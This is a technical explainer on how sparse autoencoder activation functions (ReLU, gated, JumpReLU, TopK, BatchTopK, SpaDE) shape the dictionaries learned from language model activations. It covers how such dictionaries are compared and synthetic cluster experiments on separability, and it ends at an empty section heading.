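# How sparse autoencoder architecture changes the learned feature decomposition

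## Sparse autoencoders, their activation functions, and how two dictionaries are compared

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, apply it mostly to language models. They hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as a script, a monument or a grammatical role. The several designs in use differ mainly in the rule that determines which directions count as present in a given input. Two designs trained on the same model often learn different lists, and it can be hard to tell whether the rule, the training procedure or chance caused the difference. Finding out requires exact definitions of the designs and an agreed way to judge when two lists are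 alike.

### From neurons to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which a sparse autoencoder decomposes. Reading this vector one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, where a concept is any property of the input that the network represents. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a layer with n neurons can represent far more than n concepts if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts occur at once.

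For example, two neurons can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it, but the concepts can still be recovered. Each concept's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. When only the first concept is present, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so discarding negative scores leaves only the correct concept. When the first two concepts occur together, they interfere and each score drops to 0.5, which is why the scheme depends on sparsity.

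An autoencoder does this with thousands or millions of directions that nobody knows in advance. Its encoder computes a score for each learned unit, an activation function sets most of the scores to zero, and its decoder adds up the directions that remain. For an activation vector $x$ and $M$ learned units:

$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad f = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + \dots + f_M d_M + b_{dec}$$

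The score $z_i$ is the pre-activation of unit $i$, $f_i$ is its activation, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Older papers use "feature" for both these learned units and the network's concepts. To distinguish them, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned units latents. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, its size $M$ is the width, and the average number of latents active per token is L0. Some papers subtract $b_{dec}$ from $x$ before encoding, which changes only how the encoder's bias is written.

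Training adjusts all the weights so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ with few latents active. The loss includes a reconstruction error, usually a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$, and sometimes an extra term to help training. The five common designs differ in $\sigma$ and the penalty.

### ReLU, shrinkage and the gated design

The original design uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative pre-activations by zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number of active latents has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so the loss penalises the sum of the activations instead. This is the L1 penalty:

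$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + \dots + f_M)$$

The decoder directions need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise training could halve every activation, double every direction, and cut the penalty without making the activations sparser.

The L1 penalty distorts activations because it depends on their size as well as on whether they are nonzero. Take a single latent with a fixed direction, and let $a$ be its accurate activation and $f$ the activation it produces. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The gated paper gives the example of $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, where the best $f$ is one half. Researchers call this reduction shrinkage. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best $f$ is zero, so the penalty also raises the threshold at which a latent switches on.

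Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by how much an autoencoder's reconstructions would have to be rescaled to minimise the error. On a one-layer language model, ReLU autoencoders produced reconstructions that were too small, and the bias grew with $\lambda$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and optimising their activation values. In ReLU autoencoders, these values increased on average.

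The gated design removes the conflict by using two scores per latent. One opens or closes a gate and the other sets the size:

$$u = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}, \qquad v = W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}, \qquad f_i = H(u_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)$$

Here $H$ is the step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. A penalty on the gate alone would leave the sizes unbiased, but a step function is flat on both sides of the jump and gives gradient descent nothing to work with. The loss gets around this with three terms:

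$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(u)) \rVert^2$$

The L1 penalty falls on the positive part of the gate scores. The third term trains the same scores to reconstruct $x$ through a frozen copy of the decoder, so the gate learns which latents are useful. Freezing the copy keeps this side task from altering the dictionary, and results got worse when the team left it unfrozen. Gated autoencoders showed almost no bias on the rescaling measure.

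The team froze the directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the gated design's advantage in reconstruction. The rest must come from different encoder or decoder directions, so the choice of penalty affected which latents were learned as well as their sizes. A further experiment suggests that the encoder accounts for much of the remaining advantage. When the team replaced both encoders with an iterative search that picked latents from each dictionary, the best gated dictionary beat the best ReLU dictionary only marginally. That comparison is loose, since the best ReLU dictionary came from a run with an L0 of about 100, several times that of the best gated dictionary.

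### Gated and JumpReLU: one kind of function, two ways of training

A gated encoder as described has two full weight matrices. In practice, its designers tie them by setting each row of $W_{mag}$ to the corresponding row of $W_{gate}$ times a positive number $\rho$. This saves parameters and simplifies the encoder, and it slightly improved performance in their tests.

To see why, take one latent and set $b_{dec}$ to zero. The gate is open when $w_{gate} \cdot x + b_{gate} > 0$. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives $w_{mag} \cdot x + \rho\,b_{gate} > 0$. Adding $b_{mag}$ to both sides and moving $\rho\,b_{gate}$ across gives $v > b_{mag} - \rho\,b_{gate}$. The two scores have collapsed into one, and the latent is active when that score exceeds a threshold $\theta = b_{mag} - \rho\,b_{gate}$. Above the threshold the score passes through at full size. This is the JumpReLU function, with the ordinary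 cut-off at zero taking over wherever $\theta$ comes out negative:

$$f_i = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i > 0$$

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built an autoencoder on this function directly, with a separate learned threshold for each latent, and replaced the L1 penalty with a charge on the number of active latents:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f \rVert_0$$

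Since $\lVert f \rVert_0$ counts the active latents and ignores their sizes, nothing in this loss favours small activations. It does bring back the flat-slope problem. For any one input, a tiny change in a threshold almost always changes nothing. Averaged over many inputs, though, a threshold that moves up a little switches off a few borderline activations, and the average loss does have a slope:

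$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}L}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}(I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i) - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The quantity $I_i$ is how much the reconstruction error would grow if latent $i$, with its pre-activation exactly at the threshold, were set to zero. The density $p_i$ measures how often the pre-activation falls at that threshold. Training therefore raises the threshold when borderline activations reduce the error by less than the fixed penalty $\lambda$, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more. The training code estimates the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold using a straight-through estimator, an artificial gradient that is non-zero only for pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

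A tied gated autoencoder and a JumpReLU autoencoder can therefore compute the same functions, so any difference between their dictionaries has to come from training, not from the activation function alone. On Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, the JumpReLU paper found that JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than gated ones at every level of sparsity. The JumpReLU autoencoders also tended to have more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, although such latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000.

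### TopK, BatchTopK and a worked example

Gao and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ by construction and the main loss is $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. In the experiment with frozen latents and re-optimised sizes, TopK activations did not tend to grow, as expected without an L1 penalty. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents in their tests went dead, meaning they stopped activating on any input. To reduce this, they initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

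Under TopK, a latent can become inactive just because another latent's score rose. This makes it inconvenient to compute a few latents without the rest, so *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaces TopK with a JumpReLU threshold after training. However, Gao's team found that a threshold matched TopK only when it left fewer latents active than in training, and otherwise reconstructed worse.

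A fixed $k$ also assigns as many latents to a token that carries almost no information as to a complicated one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary by token. The loss, including the auxiliary term, is the same as TopK's. In one trained autoencoder, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so they replace batch selection with a single JumpReLU threshold for all latents. The threshold is the smallest surviving activation, averaged over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still follows this practice, training with exact batch selection and switching to a fixed threshold for inference.

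Suppose an autoencoder has four latents. Token A has pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 1.1, −0.5) and token B has (1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2). TopK uses $k = 2$, BatchTopK keeps an average of 2 latents per token across the two tokens, and JumpReLU has thresholds (0.5, 0.5, 1.15, 0.1).

| Rule | Latents active for A | Latents active for B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| TopK | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
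| BatchTopK | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 2 |

The last three rules have the same L0 but do not all select the same latents for either token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight scores (3.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0), so the high-scoring token receives three latents and the low-scoring one receives one. JumpReLU keeps latent 4 for B at a score of 0.2 but drops latent 3 for A at 1.1, because each latent has its own threshold. A tied gated encoder reproduces the JumpReLU row exactly if $\rho$ is 1, the magnitude biases are zero and the gate biases are (−0.5, −0.5, −1.15, −0.1). The ReLU row has an L0 of 3.5 rather than 2, so the ReLU autoencoder would need to be trained with a larger $\lambda$ before a real comparison.

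The example gives every rule the same pre-activations to isolate the effect of selection. Real autoencoders train their encoder and decoder with the rule in place, so which latents the rule keeps early in training affects the gradients and therefore the directions the autoencoder learns.

Transcoders and crosscoders use the same encoders and activation functions as sparse autoencoders but are trained on different targets. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep the original autoencoder's ReLU and L1 penalty and change only the error term, to $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$, where MLP is the layer being imitated and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. Its latents therefore describe what the layer computes rather than a state the network has already reached.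 A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reconstructs several activation vectors at once, from different layers or different networks. Each latent has one activation shared across the vectors and a separate decoder direction for each, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors. The BatchTopK version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) selects latents by their activation times the summed lengths of their decoder directions, so a latent's rank depends on both networks.

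### Receptive fields and boundaries

The table lists which latents are active for two particular vectors. The same question asked of every possible vector gives each latent a territory. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, borrow a term from neuroscience and define the receptive field of latent $i$ as the set of all activation vectors on which it is active:

$$F_i = \{\,x : f_i(x) > 0\,\}$$

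A boundary is the surface where a latent switches on or off, or where one latent replaces another. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the boundary is flat and depends only on that latent's score, while for TopK it also depends on the other latents' scores.

If token A's third pre-activation rises from 1.1 to 1.3 and everything else stays fixed, the four activation functions give different results. Under ReLU, nothing switches on or off, because latent 3 was already active. Under JumpReLU, latent 3 turns on at 1.15 and latent 2 stays on. Under TopK, latent 3 replaces latent 2 when its pre-activation passes 1.2, although latent 2's pre-activation has not changed. Under BatchTopK, both stay on throughout. If the third pre-activation fell instead, BatchTopK would keep latent 3 active until it dropped below 0.4, when latent 2 on token B would take the slot. During training, a BatchTopK boundary therefore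 depends on the other tokens in the batch, and it becomes fixed only when the threshold replaces the ranking.

### When two latents count as the same

Shuffling a dictionary's latents doesn't change its reconstructions, so latent 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 12 in another. Any comparison must therefore begin by pairing up latents from the two dictionaries. The standard way to compare two latents is by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

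The simplest method takes each latent in the first dictionary and finds the nearest one in the second. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and counts a match when the cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

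Nearest-cosine matching lets several latents share a partner. One-to-one matching does not, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents $a_1$ and $a_2$ have cosines of 0.95 and 0.80 with $b_1$, but only 0.30 and 0.20 with $b_2$. Under nearest cosine, both match $b_1$. One-to-one matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, but the second pair's cosine of 0.20 is too low to count as a match. This pattern appears when the second dictionary merges into one latent what the first splits into several. Nearest cosine tests whether the second dictionary has a similar direction at all, while one-to-one matching tests whether it has as many separate latents for that direction as the first.

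The choice has mattered little in repeated runs of a single design. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same fraction of shared latents either way, and Gerasimov's team found that the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%. Neither check covers dictionaries with different designs or widths, where merging and splitting are more likely.

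Paulo and Belrose also use a stricter test. They match encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same test. Including the encoder makes sense for questions about boundaries, because the encoder weights help determine where a latent is active, while the decoder determines only what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

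Some papers report one number for a whole dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend the mean correlation coefficient, which averages the absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing $P$ of $n$ latents:

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{P} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert b_j \rVert}$$

The score equals 1 when two dictionaries are the same up to the order and scale of their latents. In synthetic data, where the true directions are known, the same formula measures how well an autoencoder has recovered them. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a direction and its exact opposite count as identical. The score is also an average, so 0.7 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.7, or that 60% of pairs match perfectly and the rest are at 0.25. Paulo and Belrose found that real dictionaries look more like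 the second case, with one cluster of close pairs and another of poor ones.

None of these numbers depends on the activation function. Two autoencoders with identical encoder and decoder weights, one with ReLU and one with JumpReLU, would match perfectly and still have different latents active on tokens A and B. Checking whether a boundary has moved requires comparing which inputs activate each latent as well as its direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests also reporting how many matched pairs contain latents that change the network's output in the same way when removed. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

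### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If two designs yield different dictionaries, the activation function is one possible cause among several. L0 is the most troublesome of the others, because changing L0 alone changes the latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports synthetic experiments in which an autoencoder with too low an L0 blended correlated concepts into the same latents, and the blended dictionary reconstructed its inputs better than the true one could at that L0. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction reproduces, therefore cannot settle which of two dictionaries is right. Matching L0 is easy for TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, because the experimenter sets it directly. For ReLU, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, L0 depends on $\lambda$, so the experimenter has to train several with different values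 of $\lambda$ and choose the one whose L0 is closest. Bussmann and colleagues object that the JumpReLU paper's comparisons, made in this way, pair autoencoders with clearly different L0.

Width matters for a similar reason, since a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and reaches a low error more easily. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a latent at every point, but nobody would learn anything from it. Width also affects agreement between runs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be lower in wider dictionaries. The gated paper gave its ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to make up for the extra computation that gated training needs. That is fair as a test of efficiency, but the difference in width rules out a clean comparison of the dictionaries.

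Two dictionaries being compared should be trained on the same kind and amount of data. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, longer training made runs more similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data* reports that autoencoders trained on reduced data matched its full-data reference on several metrics at small budgets, but similar scores do not guarantee that the autoencoders learned the same latents. Gemma Scope, a public suite of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, uses one learning rate and one batch size throughout, but its narrowest autoencoders were trained on 4 billion tokens and its widest on 16 billion. Differences between widths within the suite may therefore also reflect differences in the amount of data.

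The remaining choices are in the training recipe, which includes starting weights, learning rate, constraints on the decoder, and the treatment of dead latents. Some of these choices come with the design. TopK has its auxiliary loss, the original gated design periodically restarts dead latents, and the original JumpReLU loss has neither, so in practice a comparison of activation functions often compares training methods as well. Shared starting weights can also create false agreement between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every autoencoder in the suite began from the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights, and they suspect that this helped another group find matching latents in adjacent layers. Even two runs of one design disagree somewhat when their seeds differ, so a comparison between designs needs that disagreement as its baseline, measured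 at the same L0 and width on the same data.

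## Clusters of known shape: what each activation function can separate

Nobody knows the correct dictionary for a language model, so when two designs learn different ones, nobody can check either against it. With artificial data, an experimenter can place clusters of points at chosen positions, treat each cluster as a concept, and calculate which clusters a single latent could isolate. Hindupur and colleagues combined such calculations with experiments on four designs. They argue that each activation function limits the shapes that receptive fields can take, and so suits some arrangements of concepts better than others.

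### Encoders as projections

An activation function turns the list of pre-activations $v$ into a sparser list. ReLU and TopK both do this by choosing the nearest list in a permitted set $S$:

$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2$$

Each activation function projects its input $v$ onto a set $S$, meaning that it returns the point in $S$ closest to $v$. The functions differ in which set they use. For ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative entries. For TopK, it contains every such list with at most $k$ non-zero entries. If $v = (2, 2.2, -1)$, ReLU returns $(2, 2.2, 0)$. TopK with $k = 1$ returns $(0, 2.2, 0)$, because zeroing the 2 adds 4 to the squared distance, while zeroing the 2.2 would add 4.84.

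JumpReLU fits less neatly, because Hindupur and colleagues have to write it as a sum of two projections, a shifted ReLU and a step function. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper mainly about latents with negative activations, covers all three functions with a slightly broader definition, in which the chosen list minimises half the squared distance plus a penalty. For JumpReLU, the penalty is a fixed amount $c$ for each non-zero entry. Zeroing a positive score $z$ adds $z^2/2$ to the total and keeping it adds $c$, so the score is kept when it exceeds $\sqrt{2c}$. A threshold of 1 corresponds to $c = 1/2$.

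The encoder's weights map activations to the scores that these projections act on, so the weights and the projection together determine each latent's receptive field. Concepts occupy regions of activation space, so if each latent should be active on exactly one concept, the concepts must have shapes that receptive fields can match. Hindupur's team calls this correspondence a duality because one can infer an assumption about the data from the encoder, or design an encoder from knowledge of the data.

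### Half-spaces and cones

A ReLU latent with encoder weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active where $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is a half-space, or everything on one side of a flat surface. A JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta$ is active where $w \cdot x + b > \theta$, which is also a half-space. A ReLU latent with bias $b - \theta$ is active on exactly the same inputs, although its activations are smaller by $\theta$. Tied gated encoders compute the JumpReLU function, so their latents are also active on half-spaces. Since all three designs have the same shapes available, any differences between their boundaries must come from where training places them.

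The matching assumption about the data is linear separability, meaning that a flat surface can put the concept on one side and everything else on the other. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that one ReLU latent can isolate a concept if and only if the smallest convex region around the concept does not touch the smallest convex region around all the other data.

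Under TopK, a latent's activity depends on how its score ranks. Take two latents with encoder weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and no biases:

| Point | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | TopK, $k = 1$ | JumpReLU, $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | latent 2 | both |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.88 | latent 2 | neither |

The lower point is the upper one multiplied by 0.4, which shrinks both scores by the same factor. TopK makes the same selection for both points because it depends only on the order of the scores, which here is set by the angle. JumpReLU sets both of the lower point's scores to zero because its smaller magnitude puts them below the threshold.

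Latent 2 outranks latent 1 when $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 > x_1$, which simplifies to $x_2 > x_1/3$. The boundary is a line through the origin at about 18 degrees, halfway between the two latents' directions. TopK also requires a positive score, so latent 2 is active in a wedge from 18 to 127 degrees. Adding a third latent at (0.6, 0.8) narrows that wedge to 18 to 45 degrees, even though latent 2's weights don't change. Under JumpReLU, adding the third latent doesn't move latent 2's boundary.

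In more dimensions, a given set of $k$ latents is active where every latent in the set scores higher than all $M - k$ others. Each of these $k(M - k)$ comparisons gives a flat boundary through the origin, and together the boundaries enclose a pyramid that widens without end. A latent's receptive field is the union of the pyramids for every active set that includes it. Hindupur's team concludes that TopK suits concepts that lie in different directions from the origin.

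Such a union need not be convex. Zhang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with $k = 2$ and three latents whose scores are $1$, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. The latent with the constant score is active at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, but not at $x = 0$, where the other two both score 2. No half-space contains both $-2$ and $2$ but excludes $0$. For fixed weights, ranking can only remove points from a latent's ReLU half-space. This helps if the removed points belong to other concepts and hurts if they belong to the latent's own concept.

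Later work, such as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), repeats the summary that ReLU needs linear separability and TopK needs angular separability. The TopK part holds only when latents have no biases of their own. Hindupur's analysis leaves these out and allows only a shared bias, which moves the tips of all the pyramids together. Bussmann and colleagues include a bias for each latent in their definition of TopK, so the ranking of latents can depend on an input's magnitude as well as its direction. If latent 1 in the example has a bias of 0.5, it outranks latent 2 at (2, 1), by 2.5 to 2.2, but at (6, 3), in the same direction, latent 2 outranks it by 6.6 to 6.5.

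Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, derive the general shape by rewriting each score in terms of a distance:

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i\big), \qquad \alpha_i = 2b_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every latent, so the latent with the smallest squared distance after subtracting its offset $\alpha_i$ has the highest score. This divides space into a power diagram, which assigns each point to the nearest centre when the offsets are equal. Its cells can be closed on every side, so a TopK encoder with suitable biases could surround a cluster near the origin, which no cone can do.

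### BatchTopK: competition in training, one threshold in use

Under BatchTopK, which latents are active for a point can depend on the other points in the batch. Suppose the two points in the table form a training batch, with an average of one active latent per point. The two largest of the four scores are 2.2 and 2, so (2, 1) keeps both latents and (0.8, 0.4) keeps none, as under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1. If the batch instead pairs (2, 1) with (6, 3), whose scores are 6 and 6.6, then (2, 1) keeps none. The angle of $x$ therefore no longer determines which latents are active.

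Real batches make this less erratic. Bussmann and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, so with $k = 32$ the cut-off was the 131,072nd largest activation. One token can hardly move such a cut-off, so the boundaries are already close to flat during training. The global threshold used after training, which the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats as part of the design, makes each receptive field an exact half-space, $w_i \cdot x + b_i > \theta$, whatever the other latents do. In use, BatchTopK's boundaries are therefore more like JumpReLU's than TopK's.

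BatchTopK still differs from JumpReLU in using the same threshold $\theta$ for every latent. JumpReLU can raise one latent's threshold without changing the size of the activations that still pass. BatchTopK can move a latent's boundary only by changing the latent's weights or bias, which also changes its activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this partly explains why JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B did much better than BatchTopK ones at high L0 on sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can classify text. A single threshold may let some latents fire too often and others too rarely.

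Competition across the batch might also favour particular latents. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes an "activation lottery" in which rare but very large activations crowd out moderate, more frequent ones. Its method lets only the latents with the largest total activity in a batch compete. On the small language model Pythia-160M, this made two to three times as many latents active on over 10% of tokens, with comparable reconstruction. However, the filter is biased towards frequently active latents by construction, so the increase is weak evidence that BatchTopK had suppressed useful ones. A synthetic test with known concepts could have settled the question, but the filtered autoencoders trained poorly on it, while BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance.

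### SpaDE: positions instead of directions

Hindupur and colleagues used their own argument to design a new autoencoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). They wanted receptive fields that could fit around a cluster wherever it lay, and a number of active latents that could vary from one input to the next. Each SpaDE latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a position in activation space, and its score falls with the squared distance from $x$ to that position:

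$$f(x) = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x)), \qquad d_i(x) = \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2$$

Sparsemax projects the scores onto the lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that what remains sums to 1. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the point (0.8, 0.4) has squared distances to them of 0.20 and 0.04. The activations are 0.42 and 0.58 when $\lambda = 1$, and 0 and 1 when $\lambda = 10$. Training adjusts $\lambda$, which controls how many latents are active for a point. A penalty multiplies each activation by the squared distance to its prototype, which pulls prototypes towards the data.

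For any fixed set of active latents, the squared length of $x$ cancels out when distances are compared. The boundaries are therefore flat, as in the other designs, but the pieces fit together around a prototype. SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by Euclidean distance. Unlike the other designs, it cannot represent a stronger concept just by increasing that concept's latent, because the activations always sum to 1. The encoder has to shift weight between prototypes instead.

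### Six clusters in a plane

The separability experiment used six round clusters in two dimensions. Their centres were 60 degrees apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. Each cluster had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each direction. Hindupur's team trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders with 128 latents each, over a similar range of L0. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (how much of a latent's activity falls on the target cluster) and recall (how much of the cluster it covers). An F1 of 1 means the latent is active on the whole cluster and nowhere else.

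Up to rotation, the outer clusters sit at (3, 0), (−1.5, 2.6) and (−1.5, −2.6). The sides of the triangle they form pass 1.5 units from the origin, so all three inner clusters lie inside it. Any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains a corner of the triangle, so a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent cannot isolate an inner cluster, though it can isolate an outer one.

ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if it covers its target and two other clusters of the same size. A half-plane can do slightly better. For example, $0.87x_1 + 0.5x_2 > 0.43$ contains the inner cluster at (0.5, 0.87) and just one other cluster, for an F1 of about 0.67. The half-space shape therefore explains why no latent reached 1 on an inner cluster, but training or the handling of biases must account for the gap between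 0.5 and 0.67.

TopK's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. The six clusters lie in six different directions, as TopK assumes, so six latents pointing at the centres would isolate every cluster with $k = 1$, each in its own 60-degree wedge. Yet TopK did somewhat poorly on both inner and outer clusters. The team suggests that latents varied in quality, since the best one captured the outer cluster well. They also report in the appendix that TopK had learned a redundant solution, with two latents serving as perpendicular axes for all the data. The smallest $k$ they tried was 4, and two active latents are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, so TopK's reconstruction loss did not reward learning one latent per cluster. The activation function limits which boundaries a design can learn, and the loss and the choice of $k$ affect which of those it learns.

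SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. TopK had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs, so comparing them on that measure would not have revealed SpaDE's advantage.

### Single latents and groups of latents

A dictionary can still represent a concept even if every single latent scores low on it. Like the previous half-plane, $x_2 > 0.43$ contains the inner cluster at (0.5, 0.87) and one outer cluster, but the outer cluster is a different one. Only the inner cluster lies in both half-planes, so two ReLU latents that each score about 0.67 could identify it almost perfectly when both are active.

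Zhang and colleagues prove that some finite group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if and only if the smallest convex region around it contains no other data, not even at its edge. A surrounded cluster meets this condition, but a ring with another cluster inside it does not. In their two-dimensional experiment with eight separate clusters, the best single ReLU latent for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. For TopK, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These figures come from the best of ten seeds, so they indicate what a design can achieve, not how it typically performs.

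The same team tested ten image classes and five levels of star rating in Yelp reviews. For 12 of these 15 concepts, a single TopK latent scored highest of any latent or group in either design. When only ReLU latents and groups were compared, a group scored highest for 13 of the 15. These results support the view that competition gives individual TopK latents more flexible boundaries, and they suggest that TopK's poor result in the plane had more to do with that set-up than with cones. In a ReLU dictionary, someone who labels latents one at a time would miss a surrounded concept, but might still find it by reading several latents together.

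### Clusters of different dimension

Hindupur's team also tested intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a concept varies. They built five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Each cluster had the same total variance, spread evenly over its dimensions, and the smaller subspaces lay inside the larger ones. The autoencoders had 512 latents.

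TopK activates $k$ latents for every input, so it used the same number for every cluster. Its error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. With one choice of settings, SpaDE's number of active latents matched the cluster's dimension almost exactly.

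TopK struggles because each active latent adds only one direction. If the same $k$ perpendicular directions were used for every point in a cluster of dimension $d$, the reconstruction would miss a fraction $1 - k/d$ of the variance. For $k = 32$ and $d = 62$, that is 48%. TopK can do somewhat better by choosing different latents for different points.

The results support the rule that $k$ must exceed the dimension only roughly, because the team tested only powers of two from 4 to 256, and each dimension is two less than a power of two. For the 62-dimensional cluster, the crossing could be anywhere between 32 and 64. By the calculation above, 50 perpendicular directions would be enough for an error of 20%.

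The failure comes from fixing the number of active latents per input, not from ranking them, so it may not extend to BatchTopK, which the experiment did not test. BatchTopK might still divide its latents poorly between the clusters. Because the clusters have equal total variance, the 126-dimensional one varies less than a quarter as much along each direction as the 6-dimensional one, so ranking across the batch might favour the 6-dimensional cluster's larger activations.

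### A small language model and an image model

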